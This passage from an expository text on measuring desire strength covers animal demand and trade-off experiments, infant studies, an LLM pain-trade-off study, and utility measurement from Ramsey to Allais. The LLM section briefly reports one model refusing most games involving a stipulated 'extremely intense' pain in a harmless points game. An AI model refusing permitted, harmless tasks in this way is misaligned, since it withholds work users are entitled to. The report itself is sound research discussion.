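How often an observer looks can also change which desire seems stronger. Burdman thinks it is an open question whether addicts' cravings are especially strong motivationally, because addicts can typically resist any particular one. Much of the difficulty of abstaining comes from how often the cravings return. Suppose a man has 20 cravings a day and resists each independently with a probability of 0.95. His chance of getting through a day without giving in is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, and his chance of getting through a week is less than one in a thousand. Someone who checks on him every Sunday will find that he has relapsed every week and may conclude that his desire for the drug is overpowering, although counting the cravings would show that he resists 19 out of 20.

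It is therefore better to watch the same person in different conditions. Suppose a smoker says he wants to quit. An observer could note whether he smokes after a good night's sleep and after a row with his boss, and when the cigarettes are in his pocket, in a drawer upstairs or in a shop half an hour away. If he smokes whenever a packet is within reach but never walks to the shop, his desire to smoke outweighs his desire to quit only when smoking is easy. If he walks there in the rain, his desire to smoke is stronger than that.

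The observer should also find out whether the person changed his own incentives beforehand. Mele describes someone who decides on Wednesday to work late on Friday, and emails her friends that she won't be at the pub because she knows they would make fun of her if she then turned up. When she works late on Friday, she may still want a drink more than she wants to finish her work, and be staying at her desk partly to avoid the jokes. Her email on Wednesday is better evidence of how much she wanted to get the work done than her staying late on Friday.

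An observer's report should be as specific as the evidence. "He wants to smoke more than he wants to quit" could be true of a smoker's motivation at a party but false of his values, or of what he does on most mornings. It would be more accurate to say that when he has been drinking and someone offers him a cigarette, his desire to smoke usually moves him more than his desire to quit, and that on other days he goes out of his way to avoid being offered one.

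## Measuring strength by the price an agent will pay

An observer could compare the smoker's desires for a cigarette and for his newspaper without making him choose between them. She could leave the cigarette packet a little further away each evening until he stops fetching it, then do the same with the newspaper. If he will walk twenty minutes for a cigarette but only five for the newspaper, his desire to smoke is probably stronger, at least in the evenings.

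An agent's reservation price for something is the most it will give up or endure to get it. This can be measured in money, distance, effort or anything else the agent would rather avoid, as long as it is equally unwelcome in each case. The method needs no speech, so researchers often use it with animals. In a common version, a rat has to press a lever more times for each successive reward until it stops trying.

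A reservation price suits things an agent gets whole or not at all, such as a house or a nest box. It suits food less well, because an animal may respond to a higher price by taking less food instead of giving up.

### Demand curves and elasticity

A demand curve shows how much of something an agent takes at each price. Its elasticity is the percentage change in the amount taken, divided by the percentage change in price. The midpoint formula measures each change against the average of the old and new values, so it gives the same answer whether the price goes up or down. If the price changes from P₁ to P₂ and the amount from Q₁ to Q₂, then

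elasticity = [(Q₂ − Q₁) ÷ ½(Q₁ + Q₂)] ÷ [(P₂ − P₁) ÷ ½(P₁ + P₂)]

Suppose a rat must press a lever once for each food pellet and once for each visit to a toy, and the requirement then rises to two presses for both.

| | Taken at 1 press | Taken at 2 presses | Change in amount | Change in price | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food pellets | 100 | 95 | −5 ÷ 97.5 = −0.05 | 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67 | −0.08 |
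| Toy visits | 60 | 30 | −30 ÷ 45 = −0.67 | 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67 | −1.0 |

Economists call demand inelastic when the elasticity is between 0 and −1, and elastic when it is below −1. Some animal researchers treat a resource as a necessity if demand for it is inelastic and as a luxury if demand is elastic. The toy is exactly on the border, because the rat spends 60 presses a day on it at either price. Its spending on food rises from 100 presses a day to 190.

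These figures rank food above the toy only in how well the rat keeps up its consumption when the number of presses required doubles. They don't show that it wants food 13 times as much, what would happen at 50 presses a pellet, or whether a rat that has just eaten would prefer one more pellet to one visit to the toy.

### Mink and weighted doors

Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, used prices to find out what mink miss when they live in bare wire cages. In the wild, mink use several nests and hunt on land and in water. Eight male and eight female mink lived alone, each in a farm cage that opened onto seven compartments. Six of these had different contents: a pool of water, a raised platform, new objects such as traffic cones, a second nest made of hay, toys, and a tunnel. The seventh was empty, to show how much the mink would pay just for more space.

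A mink had to push open a door to enter a compartment. The researchers increased the weight on the doors from 0 to 1.25 kilograms in steps of 0.25 kilograms, keeping each weight in place for a week. Female mink weigh about 1 kilogram and males nearly 2.

The pool ranked first on every measure the researchers calculated. The mink's reservation price was highest for the pool, and their demand for it was the least elastic. Over the whole experiment, they pushed 17 per cent more weight to reach the pool than to reach the second-ranked hay nest, according to Science News' *Consumer survey*.

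The researchers then shut 14 of the mink out of one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured the stress hormone cortisol in their urine. *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, the manuscript of the same paper, reports that cortisol rose by 34 per cent when the mink couldn't reach the pool and by 50 per cent when they couldn't reach food. It didn't rise when they couldn't reach the hay nest or the empty compartment.

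This is close to what Thalberg asked for, a sign of a desire's strength that doesn't depend on what the agent ends up doing. But cortisol also helps fuel activity, and the mink whose cortisol rose most when they lost the pool also became the most active. So the rise may partly reflect exertion, although frustration could explain their extra activity.

The heaviest door in the first experiment was also too light. Most of the mink could still open it for several of the resources, so their true reservation prices might have been higher. The researchers therefore tested another 16 mink with doors of up to 3 kilograms. They also put the food behind its own door, to compare the other resources with something every mink needs.

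| Resource | Average of the heaviest doors opened (kg) |
|---|---|
| Food | 2.06 |
| Water bath | 2.00 |
| A view of the neighbouring mink | 1.69 |
| New object | 1.63 |
| Bowl of water | 1.59 |
| Tunnel | 1.31 |
| Toys | 1.28 |

The difference between food and the bath was too small to be statistically reliable. The comparison with the bowl suggests that the mink wanted the bath for more than drinking.

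### Disagreements about the best measure

In the first experiment, the mink visited every compartment less often when its door was heavier. But they stayed longer on each visit, and video recordings showed that they spent more of that time using what was in the compartment. Similarly, if petrol gets more expensive and a family starts shopping once a week instead of every day, they aren't necessarily eating less. Elasticities based on the number of visits can therefore make a desire look weaker than it is.

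Kirkden, Edwards and Broom (2003), in *A theoretical comparison of the consumer surplus and the elasticities of demand*, object to elasticity even when the researcher has measured consumption correctly. One objection is that it ignores how much work the animal has to do to keep up its consumption. Suppose our rat also takes four licks of salt a day, whether each lick requires one press or two. The elasticity is zero, which ranks salt above food. Yet the rat has made only four extra presses for salt, compared with 90 for food.

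A related objection is that elasticity doesn't separate how hard an animal will work to keep up its intake from how quickly it has had enough. The rat may take only four licks when salt takes little work to get because a fifth would make it thirsty. Its demand then looks inelastic, even if it would give up salt altogether once getting it took five presses.

Kirkden and colleagues prefer to use consumer surplus, the difference between the most an agent would have paid for what it gets and what it pays. On a graph, this is the area under the demand curve and above the price. Suppose a rat would pay up to 10 presses for its first pellet of the day, 8 for the second, 6 for the third and 4 for the fourth. It would pay up to 12 presses for its first visit to a nest and only 1 for a second. If each pellet or visit costs 2 presses, the rat takes four pellets and visits the nest once.

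- The surplus from food is (10 − 2) + (8 − 2) + (6 − 2) + (4 − 2) = 20.
- The surplus from the nest is 12 − 2 = 10.

Food has the larger surplus, but the nest has the higher reservation price, since the rat would press 12 times to get into the nest and no more than 10 times for any pellet. Both rankings are correct, because the reservation price measures how hard the rat would work for the first unit of a resource, while the surplus measures how much it would lose if someone took the resource away completely.

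Critics also object to consumer surplus because it can overrate things that animals use a lot when they take little effort to get, compared with things they need only briefly. For example, a hen may spend hours scratching in litter but only a short time each day in a nest.

Neither price elasticity nor consumer surplus accounts for how raising a resource's price also leaves the animal with less to spend. If food comes to take 190 of a rat's 200 daily presses, the rat will visit its toy less often, even if it likes the toy as much as ever. Rats in *Budget Constraints Affect Male Rats’ Choices between Differently Priced Commodities* spent a limited number of nose pokes on chocolate and vanilla soya milk. The experimenters changed the prices, sometimes adjusting the rats' budgets to compensate, and the same price change gave different elasticities with and without the adjustment.

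A researcher can instead keep prices fixed and cut the budget, which measures income elasticity. Kirkden and colleagues couldn't decide whether income elasticity or consumer surplus measures motivation more accurately. They think consumer surplus is more useful, though, because income elasticity assigns a single value to a resource whose value changes as the animal gets more of it.

Reservation price avoids some of these problems. The researcher doesn't have to decide how many minutes of swimming equal one pellet, and needs to assume only that a heavier door is harder to open, not that a 2-kilogram door is twice as hard to open as a 1-kilogram door. Without that stronger assumption, the method can only rank desires. If a mink will open a door of up to 2 kilograms for the bath but only up to 1 kilogram for the toys, it wants the bath more, but we can't say it wants it twice as much. Stronger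 animals can open heavier doors whatever is behind them, so it's safest to compare the heaviest doors that one animal will open for different things.

The choice of measure often makes little difference. *Using economic techniques*, a summary of four years of work on mink, reports that the four measures agreed well, although elasticity depended on how much effort a resource initially required. When the measures disagree, a researcher should state her question before choosing among them.

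### Hunger, time and sight

How hard an animal will work for something also depends on the conditions of the test, most obviously on how long the animal has gone without it. A rat that hasn't eaten since yesterday will press more for a pellet than one that ate an hour ago. If a researcher tests hungry rats with food and well-rested rats with a nest, the results will therefore reflect the timing of the tests more than the rats' priorities.

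Hunger can also affect how hard an animal will work for things other than food. When experimenters rationed birds' food, the birds became more willing to push weighted doors to reach resources. If they had been pushing less before to save energy, hunger should have made them less willing. Birds may therefore avoid heavy doors for some reason other than the energy it takes to open them. Those birds also responded to how heavy the previous day's door had been, so the order in which the weights are presented matters too.

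Researchers call it a closed economy when an animal can get food only by working for it. In an open economy, the animal also gets free food later, for example back in its home cage. It may then refuse to work hard for food because it can wait, and this will look like a weak desire. The mink lived in their apparatus all the time for this reason. Similarly, a child may stop working for a toy in the clinic because they have the same toy at home. Kim, Shawler and Gilroy (2026), in *Application of operant demand in autism and developmental disabilities*, reviewed 31 experiments that used demand methods with 307 people, and found that researchers still rarely examined the difference between open and closed economies.

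The length of the session can also change the ranking. In a short session a hungry hen may not have time to eat her fill, while over a whole day her hunger comes and goes. Researchers who have to compare sessions of different lengths should therefore compare equal periods within them. When experimenters cut the mink's access to all the resources from 24 hours a day to 2, the mink most reduced their use of the resources they had spent the most time using, such as the extra nest. A mink with only two hours of access has little reason to sleep through them, so this drop doesn't show that the nest is a luxury when access lasts all day.

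Short visits cause a similar problem. Pigs in one experiment pressed a panel for food or for the company of another pig, and each visit lasted a fixed time. When they had to press more times for each reward, they gave up company faster than food. This may show that they wanted company less, or only that a brief visit is worth much less to them than a longer one, while food is still valuable in small amounts.

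Seeing a thing can also make an animal want it. In *Is out of sight out of mind?*, Warburton and Mason (2003) tested six mink twice, once with the resources near the doors and once with them at a distance behind screens. Food ranked first both times, but the mink were less motivated to reach the toys when they couldn't see or smell them. Of five measures, only the highest price paid was unaffected. This supports using that measure, although an experiment with six animals could easily have missed a modest effect.

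The result affects what a farmer can learn from the pool experiment. In *To swim or not to swim* (2008), Vinke, Hansen and colleagues, including Cooper, one of the original researchers, reviewed the research on mink and water. They agreed that most mink work hard to reach a bath. But some mink never use one. Taking the bath away caused short-term stress in mink that were used to it, while mink that had never had one showed no consistent signs of missing it. The reviewers concluded that water probably creates the desire to swim in it.

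Even if the mink that pushed 2-kilogram doors wanted to swim only because they had been shown a pool, their desire was as real as any other, and the experiment still measured its strength. But the result doesn't show that a mink that has never seen a pool wants one just as badly.

### Crabs, bees and the question of pain

A motivational trade-off test measures how much harm, rather than effort, an animal will accept to get or keep something it wants. In *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, Elwood and Appel (2009) gave small electric shocks to hermit crabs inside their shells. Hermit crabs live in the empty shells of sea snails and prefer some species to others. Only crabs that got shocks left their shells, and fewer of them left shells of the species they preferred. In later work, crabs left a less preferred shell at a lower voltage, so the voltage at which a crab leaves serves as its reservation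 price for the shell.

In *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs*, Magee and Elwood (2016) explain why this is evidence against a mere reflex. If an animal's efforts to avoid a stimulus depend on what it would lose or risk by avoiding it, the animal must be taking that loss or risk into account. They made leaving the shell riskier by adding the smell of a predator, since a crab without a shell is easy prey.

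In the second half of Elwood and Appel's experiment, the experimenters offered a new shell to the crabs that had stayed in their own, which was most of them. Those that had received shocks approached the new shell sooner, inspected it for less time and were more likely to move in, so the shock had changed how much they wanted a new shell. This makes it less likely that crabs stay in better shells only because the shock feels weaker, or reaches them less well, there.

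Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, ran a similar experiment with 41 bumblebees. (Nociception is the detection of harmful stimuli, whether or not they hurt.) Each bee could drink from two feeders that held 40 per cent sugar solution and two others that held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the bee's group. The feeders had different colours and all started at room temperature. The experimenters then heated the two 40 per cent feeders to 55 °C.

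When the hot and cool feeders were equally sweet, the bees made 30 per cent of their visits to the hot ones instead of 50. The weaker the solution in the cool feeders, the more often the bees drank from the hot ones. They also learned to decide before landing. On average, a bee landed on a feeder without drinking 2.45 times in her first trip and 1.09 times in her last, so she was probably going by colour and position. She was relying on memory for both the heat and the sugar, which is good evidence that the brain weighs them up, rather than nerves near the skin.

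These tests show that an animal has two competing motives and that the strength of one affects how far the animal acts on the other, but they don't show directly that either motive involves a feeling. We could build a machine that drives over rough ground to recharge only when its battery is low enough, and nobody would conclude from this alone that rough ground hurts it.

Inferring pain from trade-offs requires assuming that similar behaviour usually has similar causes. In people, pleasure and pain seem to provide a common scale for comparing very different things, such as cold, tiredness and money, so an animal that makes similar trade-offs may also feel something. This argument is reasonable for rats, whose brains have a lot in common with ours, but weaker for crabs and weaker still for bees, because a quite different mechanism could produce much the same trade-off.

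Berridge's rats worked harder for sugar without seeming to like it more, so even in mammals, how hard an animal works for something is a better guide to wanting than to pleasure. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* makes a similar point about experiments in which bees that had just received unexpected sugar were more willing to try an ambiguous option. It suggests that researchers could describe this as increased motivation, without referring to emotion.

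Elwood and Appel say only that their results are consistent with pain, and Gibbons and colleagues say that theirs are not a formal proof. Both are right not to claim more. Someone deciding how to treat crabs may still think that a real chance of pain justifies caution, but an observer can use the voltage to measure how much a crab wants its shell without deciding whether the crab feels pain.

### What infants infer from effort

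Infants may be able to infer how much an agent wants something from the effort it will make to get it, even before they can walk. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed 80 infants cartoons of a round character with two possible companions, a square and a triangle. The character jumped over a low barrier to reach the square but turned back at a medium one, whereas it jumped over the medium barrier to reach the triangle and turned back only at a high one.

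Suppose the character acts only when the reward R of reaching a companion is greater than the cost C of getting there. Its behaviour then implies that

C(low) < R(square) < C(medium) < R(triangle) < C(high)

The refusals are essential because a character that valued both companions enough to jump any barrier could have made the same two jumps. From the jumps alone, the infants would have learned that the character was willing to make a greater effort for the triangle on one occasion, but not that it was unwilling to make the same effort for the square.

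The infants then saw the character between the two companions on level ground, where both were equally easy to reach. They looked longer when it went to the square than to the triangle, as if they had expected it to choose the triangle. A second experiment replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness, and a third used gaps of different widths, to check that infants weren't just responding to height or distance. Across all three experiments, infants looked for an average of 27 seconds when the character chose the square and 22 seconds when it chose the triangle.

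Liu and colleagues predicted the direction of the difference in the second and third experiments but not the first, and they registered the third in advance. The character had approached each companion equally often and for equally long, so the infants can't have been counting its visits. However, the triangle was paired with the larger obstacles in every experiment. An infant might have linked the triangle with more dramatic events without thinking about effort, although it isn't obvious why this would lead her to expect the character to choose it on level ground.

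This inference goes further than the barrier experiment, where infants only had to expect an efficient route to a single goal. Here they seem to have ranked two goals by how much effort an agent would make to reach each. It is unclear whether they thought of the harder actions as tiring for the character or only in terms of physics, and whether they would treat danger or mental effort in the same way.

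### Costs described to a language model

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, adapted the trade-off test to language models. They asked nine models to score as many points as possible in a game where the model had to choose 1, 2 or 3 and would get that number of points. The models were told that choosing 3 would also bring a momentary feeling of pain. Its intensity was given either as a number from 1 to 10 or in words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", and each version was run 50 times. In another set of games, the models were told that choosing 2 would bring pleasure.

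A model that weighs pain against points should choose 3 when the pain is slight and 2 when it is severe. To find where it switches, Keeling and colleagues fitted a curve to its choices:

probability of choosing 3 = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ × intensity)))

where β₀ and β₁ are numbers estimated from the data. The probability falls to one half when the intensity is −β₀ ÷ β₁. This is the most pain the model will usually accept for one extra point.

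When the game didn't mention pain or pleasure, every model chose 3 every time. When the pain's intensity was given as a number, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 at low levels and switched at higher ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain, but took the points when the alternative was pleasure. Four of the nine models made a clear trade-off in at least one version of the game, and only Command R+ did so in all of them. Even its choices were inconsistent, since it avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating".

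Training probably explains some of these results. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, which favours pursuing the user's stated goal of getting points, and to be harmless, which favours avoiding anything painful. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in about three-quarters of the games with "extremely intense" pain, and in one refusal it objected to encouraging self-harm. A switching point may therefore show where one trained policy overrides another, and doesn't necessarily measure how much the model minds pain.

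Keeling and colleagues think that some of the models have detailed representations of how strongly pain and pleasure motivate behaviour, but they leave open whether those representations motivate the models themselves. A novelist can judge how much pain a character would endure for a given reward without feeling any urge to avoid that pain, and a model trained on a great deal of human writing might do the same.

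A more basic difference is that the mink has to make a real effort to open a heavy door, while the model's pain is only described. When a model chooses 3, the text states that pain will follow, and then the game ends. Unless reading or answering the text is itself unpleasant for the model, nothing unpleasant happens to it. The points are imaginary too, so the experiment compares a described penalty with a described reward. This is closer to asking someone in a questionnaire how much pain she would accept for £100 than to offering her the money.

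Words can still convey a penalty. A threat is only words, but people give up a lot to avoid what it describes because they expect it to happen and would mind if it did. To interpret a model's choice in the same way, we would need evidence that the model expects the pain to happen to it, and that there is something for it to mind.

An experimenter could impose a real loss by giving a model a long task and offering it an extra resource only if it gives up some of its remaining steps. Running out of steps would actually stop it from finishing, whether or not the prompt mentioned this. She could then increase the number of steps it must give up until it refuses, and check that it refuses at the same point when she rewords the instructions. But losing steps matters to the model only if it wants to finish the task, so she would first have to show that it has that goal. Even then, she would have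 measured how strongly it pursues one thing compared with another, and whether it feels pain would still be a separate question, as it is with the crabs.

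## Measuring strength with gambles

Choices between gambles can show how much more an agent wants one thing than another, because anyone deciding whether to take a gamble has to weigh what she might gain against what she might lose. Neither a straight choice between two things nor the doors that a mink will open can show this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) with the foundational result that one can derive how strong a minimally rational person's preferences must be from enough facts about which things she prefers to which, as long as those things include gambles.

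### The standard gamble

Ruth would most like a holiday, then a concert, then a dinner out. An observer offers her a choice between the concert and a ticket that gives her some chance of the holiday and otherwise nothing. He raises the chance until she no longer minds which she gets, at 70 per cent. When he repeats this with the dinner in place of the concert, she becomes indifferent at 35 per cent. Economists call this procedure the standard gamble.

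To turn her answers into utilities, the observer assumes that she values a gamble at its expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He is free to choose two of the numbers, so he gives nothing a utility of 0 and the holiday a utility of 1. Then

u(concert) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

u(dinner) = 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0 = 0.35

The steps from nothing to the dinner and from the dinner to the concert are both 0.35, so getting the concert instead of the dinner matters as much to her as getting the dinner instead of nothing. He couldn't have learned this from her ranking, because she would have ranked the three in the same order if she had been indifferent at 95 per cent for the concert and 5 per cent for the dinner.

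Further choices can test these numbers. Suppose the ticket now comes with the dinner as a consolation prize. Ruth should be indifferent between this ticket and the concert when her chance of the holiday is about 54 per cent, because 0.54 × 1 + 0.46 × 0.35 = 0.70. If she requires a 65 per cent chance, the observer has made a mistake, perhaps in assuming that she chooses by expected utility.

### The choice of zero and unit

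The observer could have started with different numbers. The table multiplies each utility by ten and adds five.

| | u | 10u + 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5 |
| Dinner | 0.35 | 8.5 |
| Concert | 0.7 | 12 |
| Holiday | 1 | 15 |

On the new scale, a 70 per cent chance of the holiday is worth 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12, the same as the concert. A 35 per cent chance is worth 0.35 × 15 + 0.65 × 5 = 8.5, the same as the dinner. If each utility u becomes ku + c, where k is positive, every gamble's expected utility E becomes kE + c, because the probabilities add up to one. The gambles stay in the same order, so both scales fit the same choices.

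Such a change is a positive affine transformation, like changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* gives calendars as another example, since Christian and Buddhist calendars count the same years from different starting points.

More drastic changes to the utilities don't work. Squaring Ruth's utilities would keep the four outcomes in order, but the concert would then be worth 0.49, which would mean that she prefers a 70 per cent chance of the holiday to the concert, and she doesn't. Williams, in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, credits Leonard Savage with showing that after such a change, generally no probabilities will make the new utilities fit the agent's choices.

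We can't conclude that Ruth wants the concert twice as much as the dinner just because 0.7 is twice 0.35. On her other scale the numbers are 12 and 8.5, and neither scale is more correct. Similarly, 20 °C isn't twice as warm as 10 °C, since the same temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F. But the relative sizes of the steps are the same on both of Ruth's scales. The step from nothing to the concert is twice the step from nothing to the dinner, with steps of 0.7 and 0.35 on one scale and 7 and 3.5 on the other.

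So "she wants it twice as much" is meaningful only relative to a baseline, which here is getting nothing. If the baseline is instead an evening of ironing, with a utility of −0.7 on the first scale, the concert is worth 1.4 and the dinner 1.05, so she wants the concert only a third more. Similarly, Nadia wanted the Paris job twice as much as the Lyon job relative to getting neither. Because the observer chooses a zero and a unit separately for each person, gambles alone can't show that Ruth wants the concert more than her brother does.

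### When the agent's probabilities are unknown

The standard gamble also works only if Ruth believes the probabilities on the ticket. If she distrusts the organisers and treats a stated 70 per cent as 50, the concert is worth 0.5 to her and the observer's figure of 0.7 is too high.

Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee faced this problem when they first measured utilities from real gambles, in 1948 and 1949. Harvard students and members of the Massachusetts National Guard accepted or refused bets on poker dice, and the experimenters calculated utilities by assuming that the probabilities their subjects assigned matched the true ones. In *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (1955), Davidson, Siegel and Suppes object that one could just as reasonably assume that utility rises in proportion to money, and use the same bets to calculate the subjects' probabilities.

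Frank Ramsey had found a way around this in a 1926 essay. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* describes his problem as separating what beliefs and desires each contribute to an agent's choices. Ramsey used preferences between conditional prospects, such as getting the concert if a certain proposition is true and nothing if it is false.

The first step is to find a proposition p that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, which Ramsey called ethically neutral. "My team will win on Saturday" won't do for a football fan, because she would enjoy any prize more after a win. The agent must also think p as likely to be true as false. To check this, the observer takes two prizes, A and B, where she prefers A, and offers her a choice between:

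- A if p is true, and B if it is false
- B if p is true, and A if it is false

If she thought p more likely than not, she would take the first, and if she thought it less likely, she would take the second. Suppose she is indifferent. Writing P for her probability that p is true, we have

P × u(A) + (1 − P) × u(B) = P × u(B) + (1 − P) × u(A)

which simplifies to (2P − 1) × (u(A) − u(B)) = 0. Since she prefers A to B, the second bracket isn't zero, so P must be ½. The observer has found an even chance without assuming anything about how large her utilities are.

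He can now compare gaps. Suppose she is indifferent between "A if p is true, D if it is false" and "B if p is true, C if it is false", where A, B, C and D can be any outcomes. Then

½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C)

and multiplying by two and rearranging gives

u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D)

The gap from A to B is the same size as the gap from C to D. Suppose A is the concert, B and C are both the dinner, and D is nothing. If Ruth is indifferent between the dinner and an even chance of the concert, the dinner is halfway between nothing and the concert. The standard gamble gave the same answer but relied on the percentages on the ticket. The observer can keep finding equally spaced outcomes until he has a scale as fine as he needs.

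With this scale, he can measure how strongly she believes anything else. Suppose q is the proposition that it will snow in Oslo on Saturday, and she is indifferent between having the concert for certain and having the holiday if q is true and nothing if it is false. Then u(concert) = P(q) × u(holiday) + (1 − P(q)) × u(nothing), so

P(q) = (u(concert) − u(nothing)) ÷ (u(holiday) − u(nothing))

This is 0.7 ÷ 1 with u and 7 ÷ 10 with 10u + 5. Her degree of belief is 0.7 on both scales because the arbitrary zero and unit cancel out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the definition assumes her degrees of belief in q and in its denial add up to one.

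Working in this order avoids the circularity the observer faced in the café case. To measure her desires, he needs only one fact about her beliefs, which he can establish with a test that doesn't depend on how strong her desires are. Inverse planning, by contrast, starts from a guess about both her beliefs and her desires. Ramsey's method still assumes that she maximizes expected utility. Philosophers have also questioned whether anything is ethically neutral in Ramsey's sense. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a version of Ramsey's theorem that doesn't require anything to be.

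### The Stanford experiment

Before he became known as a philosopher of action, Davidson tried Ramsey's method on real people with the psychologist Sidney Siegel and the philosopher Patrick Suppes. Through Stanford University's employment service, they hired students for dull jobs such as stapling, at a dollar an hour. They told each student on arrival that he could instead take part in an experiment in which he would gamble with his two dollars of wages. If he lost everything, he would have to do the stapling unpaid until his time was up. Only one refused, and nineteen men took part. The experimenters had privately promised the employment service that nobody would average less than two dollars a session.

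Finding an even-odds event was hard. In pilot studies, most people preferred one side of a coin to the other, or odd numbers on a die to even ones. The experimenters then had a die made with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, because such syllables have almost no associations. They made two more dice with other syllables and switched between them, so that a run of luck with one syllable wouldn't influence the next choice. All 19 men treated these dice as even odds, to within a cent.

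Davidson and colleagues gave losing 4 cents a utility of −1 and winning 6 cents a utility of 1. They then looked for a loss, c, that would make a man indifferent between losing 4 cents for certain and an even chance of winning 6 cents or losing c. If he was indifferent, ½ × 1 + ½ × u(c) = −1, so u(c) = −3. They used c to find a win with a utility of 3, and continued until they had amounts with utilities of −5 and 5. For each indifference point, they recorded the two amounts, usually a cent or a few cents apart, between which the man switched options. They couldn't look for an amount at which he chose each option half the time, because the men almost never changed their minds about a pair of options.

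For the first man in their results, c was between 10 and 11 cents. Someone who cared only about the average payout would have accepted a possible loss of up to 14 cents.

Assigning numbers like these doesn't show that they measure anything, and Davidson and colleagues criticize Mosteller and Nogee for not testing this properly. If the scale is right, it should also predict choices that the experimenters didn't use to build it. For example, they offered this man a choice between an even chance of winning x or losing 4 cents and an even chance of winning 6 or 11 cents. His scale correctly implied that he would take the first gamble if x was 18 cents or more, and the second if x was 14 cents or less. If he had gone by average payout, he would have refused the first gamble until x passed 21 cents.

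Fifteen of the 19 men passed all the experimenters' checks of this kind, and for 12 of the 15, utility didn't rise in proportion to money. Of the four who failed, two hadn't really wanted to gamble with their wages. The other two were tense, asked for advice and seemed to know that they were choosing erratically. A failed check shows that no single scale fits all of a man's choices, but it doesn't show which choice is the exception.

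Eight of the men came back days or weeks later, and three gave exactly the same answers as before. Two of the eight came a third time. Across all the repeat sessions, the new range of amounts overlapped the earlier one in 42 of 48 comparisons. Four of the six exceptions came from one man who had some difficulty with English. The experimenters also used the scales to measure seven men's beliefs about a four-sided die. Five of the seven were consistent, and four of those five treated a one-in-four chance as slightly smaller than it was.

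These are good results for a demanding test, but the stakes were tiny. For a third of the men, the experimenters had to adjust the value of c, usually by one cent, until the first check came out right. They did this because c came from comparing a gamble with a certain loss, so a man's enjoyment of gambling for its own sake would have distorted it. The adjustment was reasonable, but it made the first check easier to pass, though not the later ones. To avoid the same distortion, they left out all the other predictions about options without risk. The experimenter also worked out each offer as he went along, so he knew which answer would support the theory.

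A year later, Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model*, measured the utility of outcomes other than money and used it to predict further choices. This extension mattered because the first method required finding outcomes at exactly equal intervals, which is feasible with cents but much harder with concerts and dinners. *Measuring the Economizing Mind* notes that Mosteller and Nogee's team and Davidson's both took their findings to support expected utility theory, although some psychological research of the time conflicted with it.

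### When the agent's language is also unknown

Every subject in these experiments understood what the experimenter was offering. In a 1980 essay, Davidson asked how an interpreter could manage without that understanding. The interpreter can't offer a stranger a gamble, because he doesn't know her word for "if", and he has to work out her beliefs, her desires and the meanings of her sentences all at once.

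Davidson started only from evidence about which of two sentences the stranger would rather were true. He thought an interpreter could learn this without knowing what either sentence meant. Instead of Ramsey's gambles, he used Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which an agent ranks propositions by how welcome they would be as news, and he replaced the propositions with the stranger's sentences.

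Some news tells nobody anything, such as "it will rain or it won't". Its value, N, is a weighted average of the values of any sentence S and its denial:

N = P(S) × u(S) + (1 − P(S)) × u(not-S)

So if S would be better than no news, not-S must be worse. An interpreter who finds that a certain word always moves sentences from better than no news to worse, or the reverse, has reason to think it means "not". Davidson used a similar but more complicated pattern to identify an expression meaning "not both", from which one can define "and", "or" and "if" in the simple sense that logicians use.

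Once the interpreter knows how the stranger builds complex sentences from simple ones, he can work out her utilities and probabilities from further comparisons she makes between sentences. If N is worth 0 to her, S is worth 1 and not-S is worth −3, she must think that S has a probability of 0.75, since 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0. The interpreter still doesn't know what S means. But if her probability for S rises sharply towards 1 whenever it starts to rain nearby, S probably means that it is raining. He can interpret sentences about things he can't see partly by noting how her confidence in one sentence affects her confidence in others. Once he has translated S, he knows what she believes to degree 0.75 and what she wants.

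Nobody has interpreted a real stranger in this way, and Davidson meant to show how the attitudes depend on one another, not to describe how people learn to understand each other. Even his starting point assumes something about the stranger's beliefs, because pointing to one of two written sentences shows which she would rather were true only if she believes that pointing will help to make it true. The method also assumes a strong form of charity, since it requires her preferences to fit Jeffrey's theory closely from the beginning. It can't be used with animals, because they have no sentences to rank.

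### Allais's choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that don't fit any assignment of utilities. In a common version, someone draws one of 100 lottery tickets. The table gives the prizes in millions of dollars.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Option B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Option C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Option D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

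Many people choose A over B, because A makes them rich for certain. They also choose D over C, because a 10 per cent chance is nearly as good as an 11 per cent chance and the prize is much bigger. If they maximize expected utility, choosing A over B means that

u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1)

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves 0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5). Choosing D over C means that

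0.90u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(0) leaves 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1). The two results contradict each other, whatever the utilities are.

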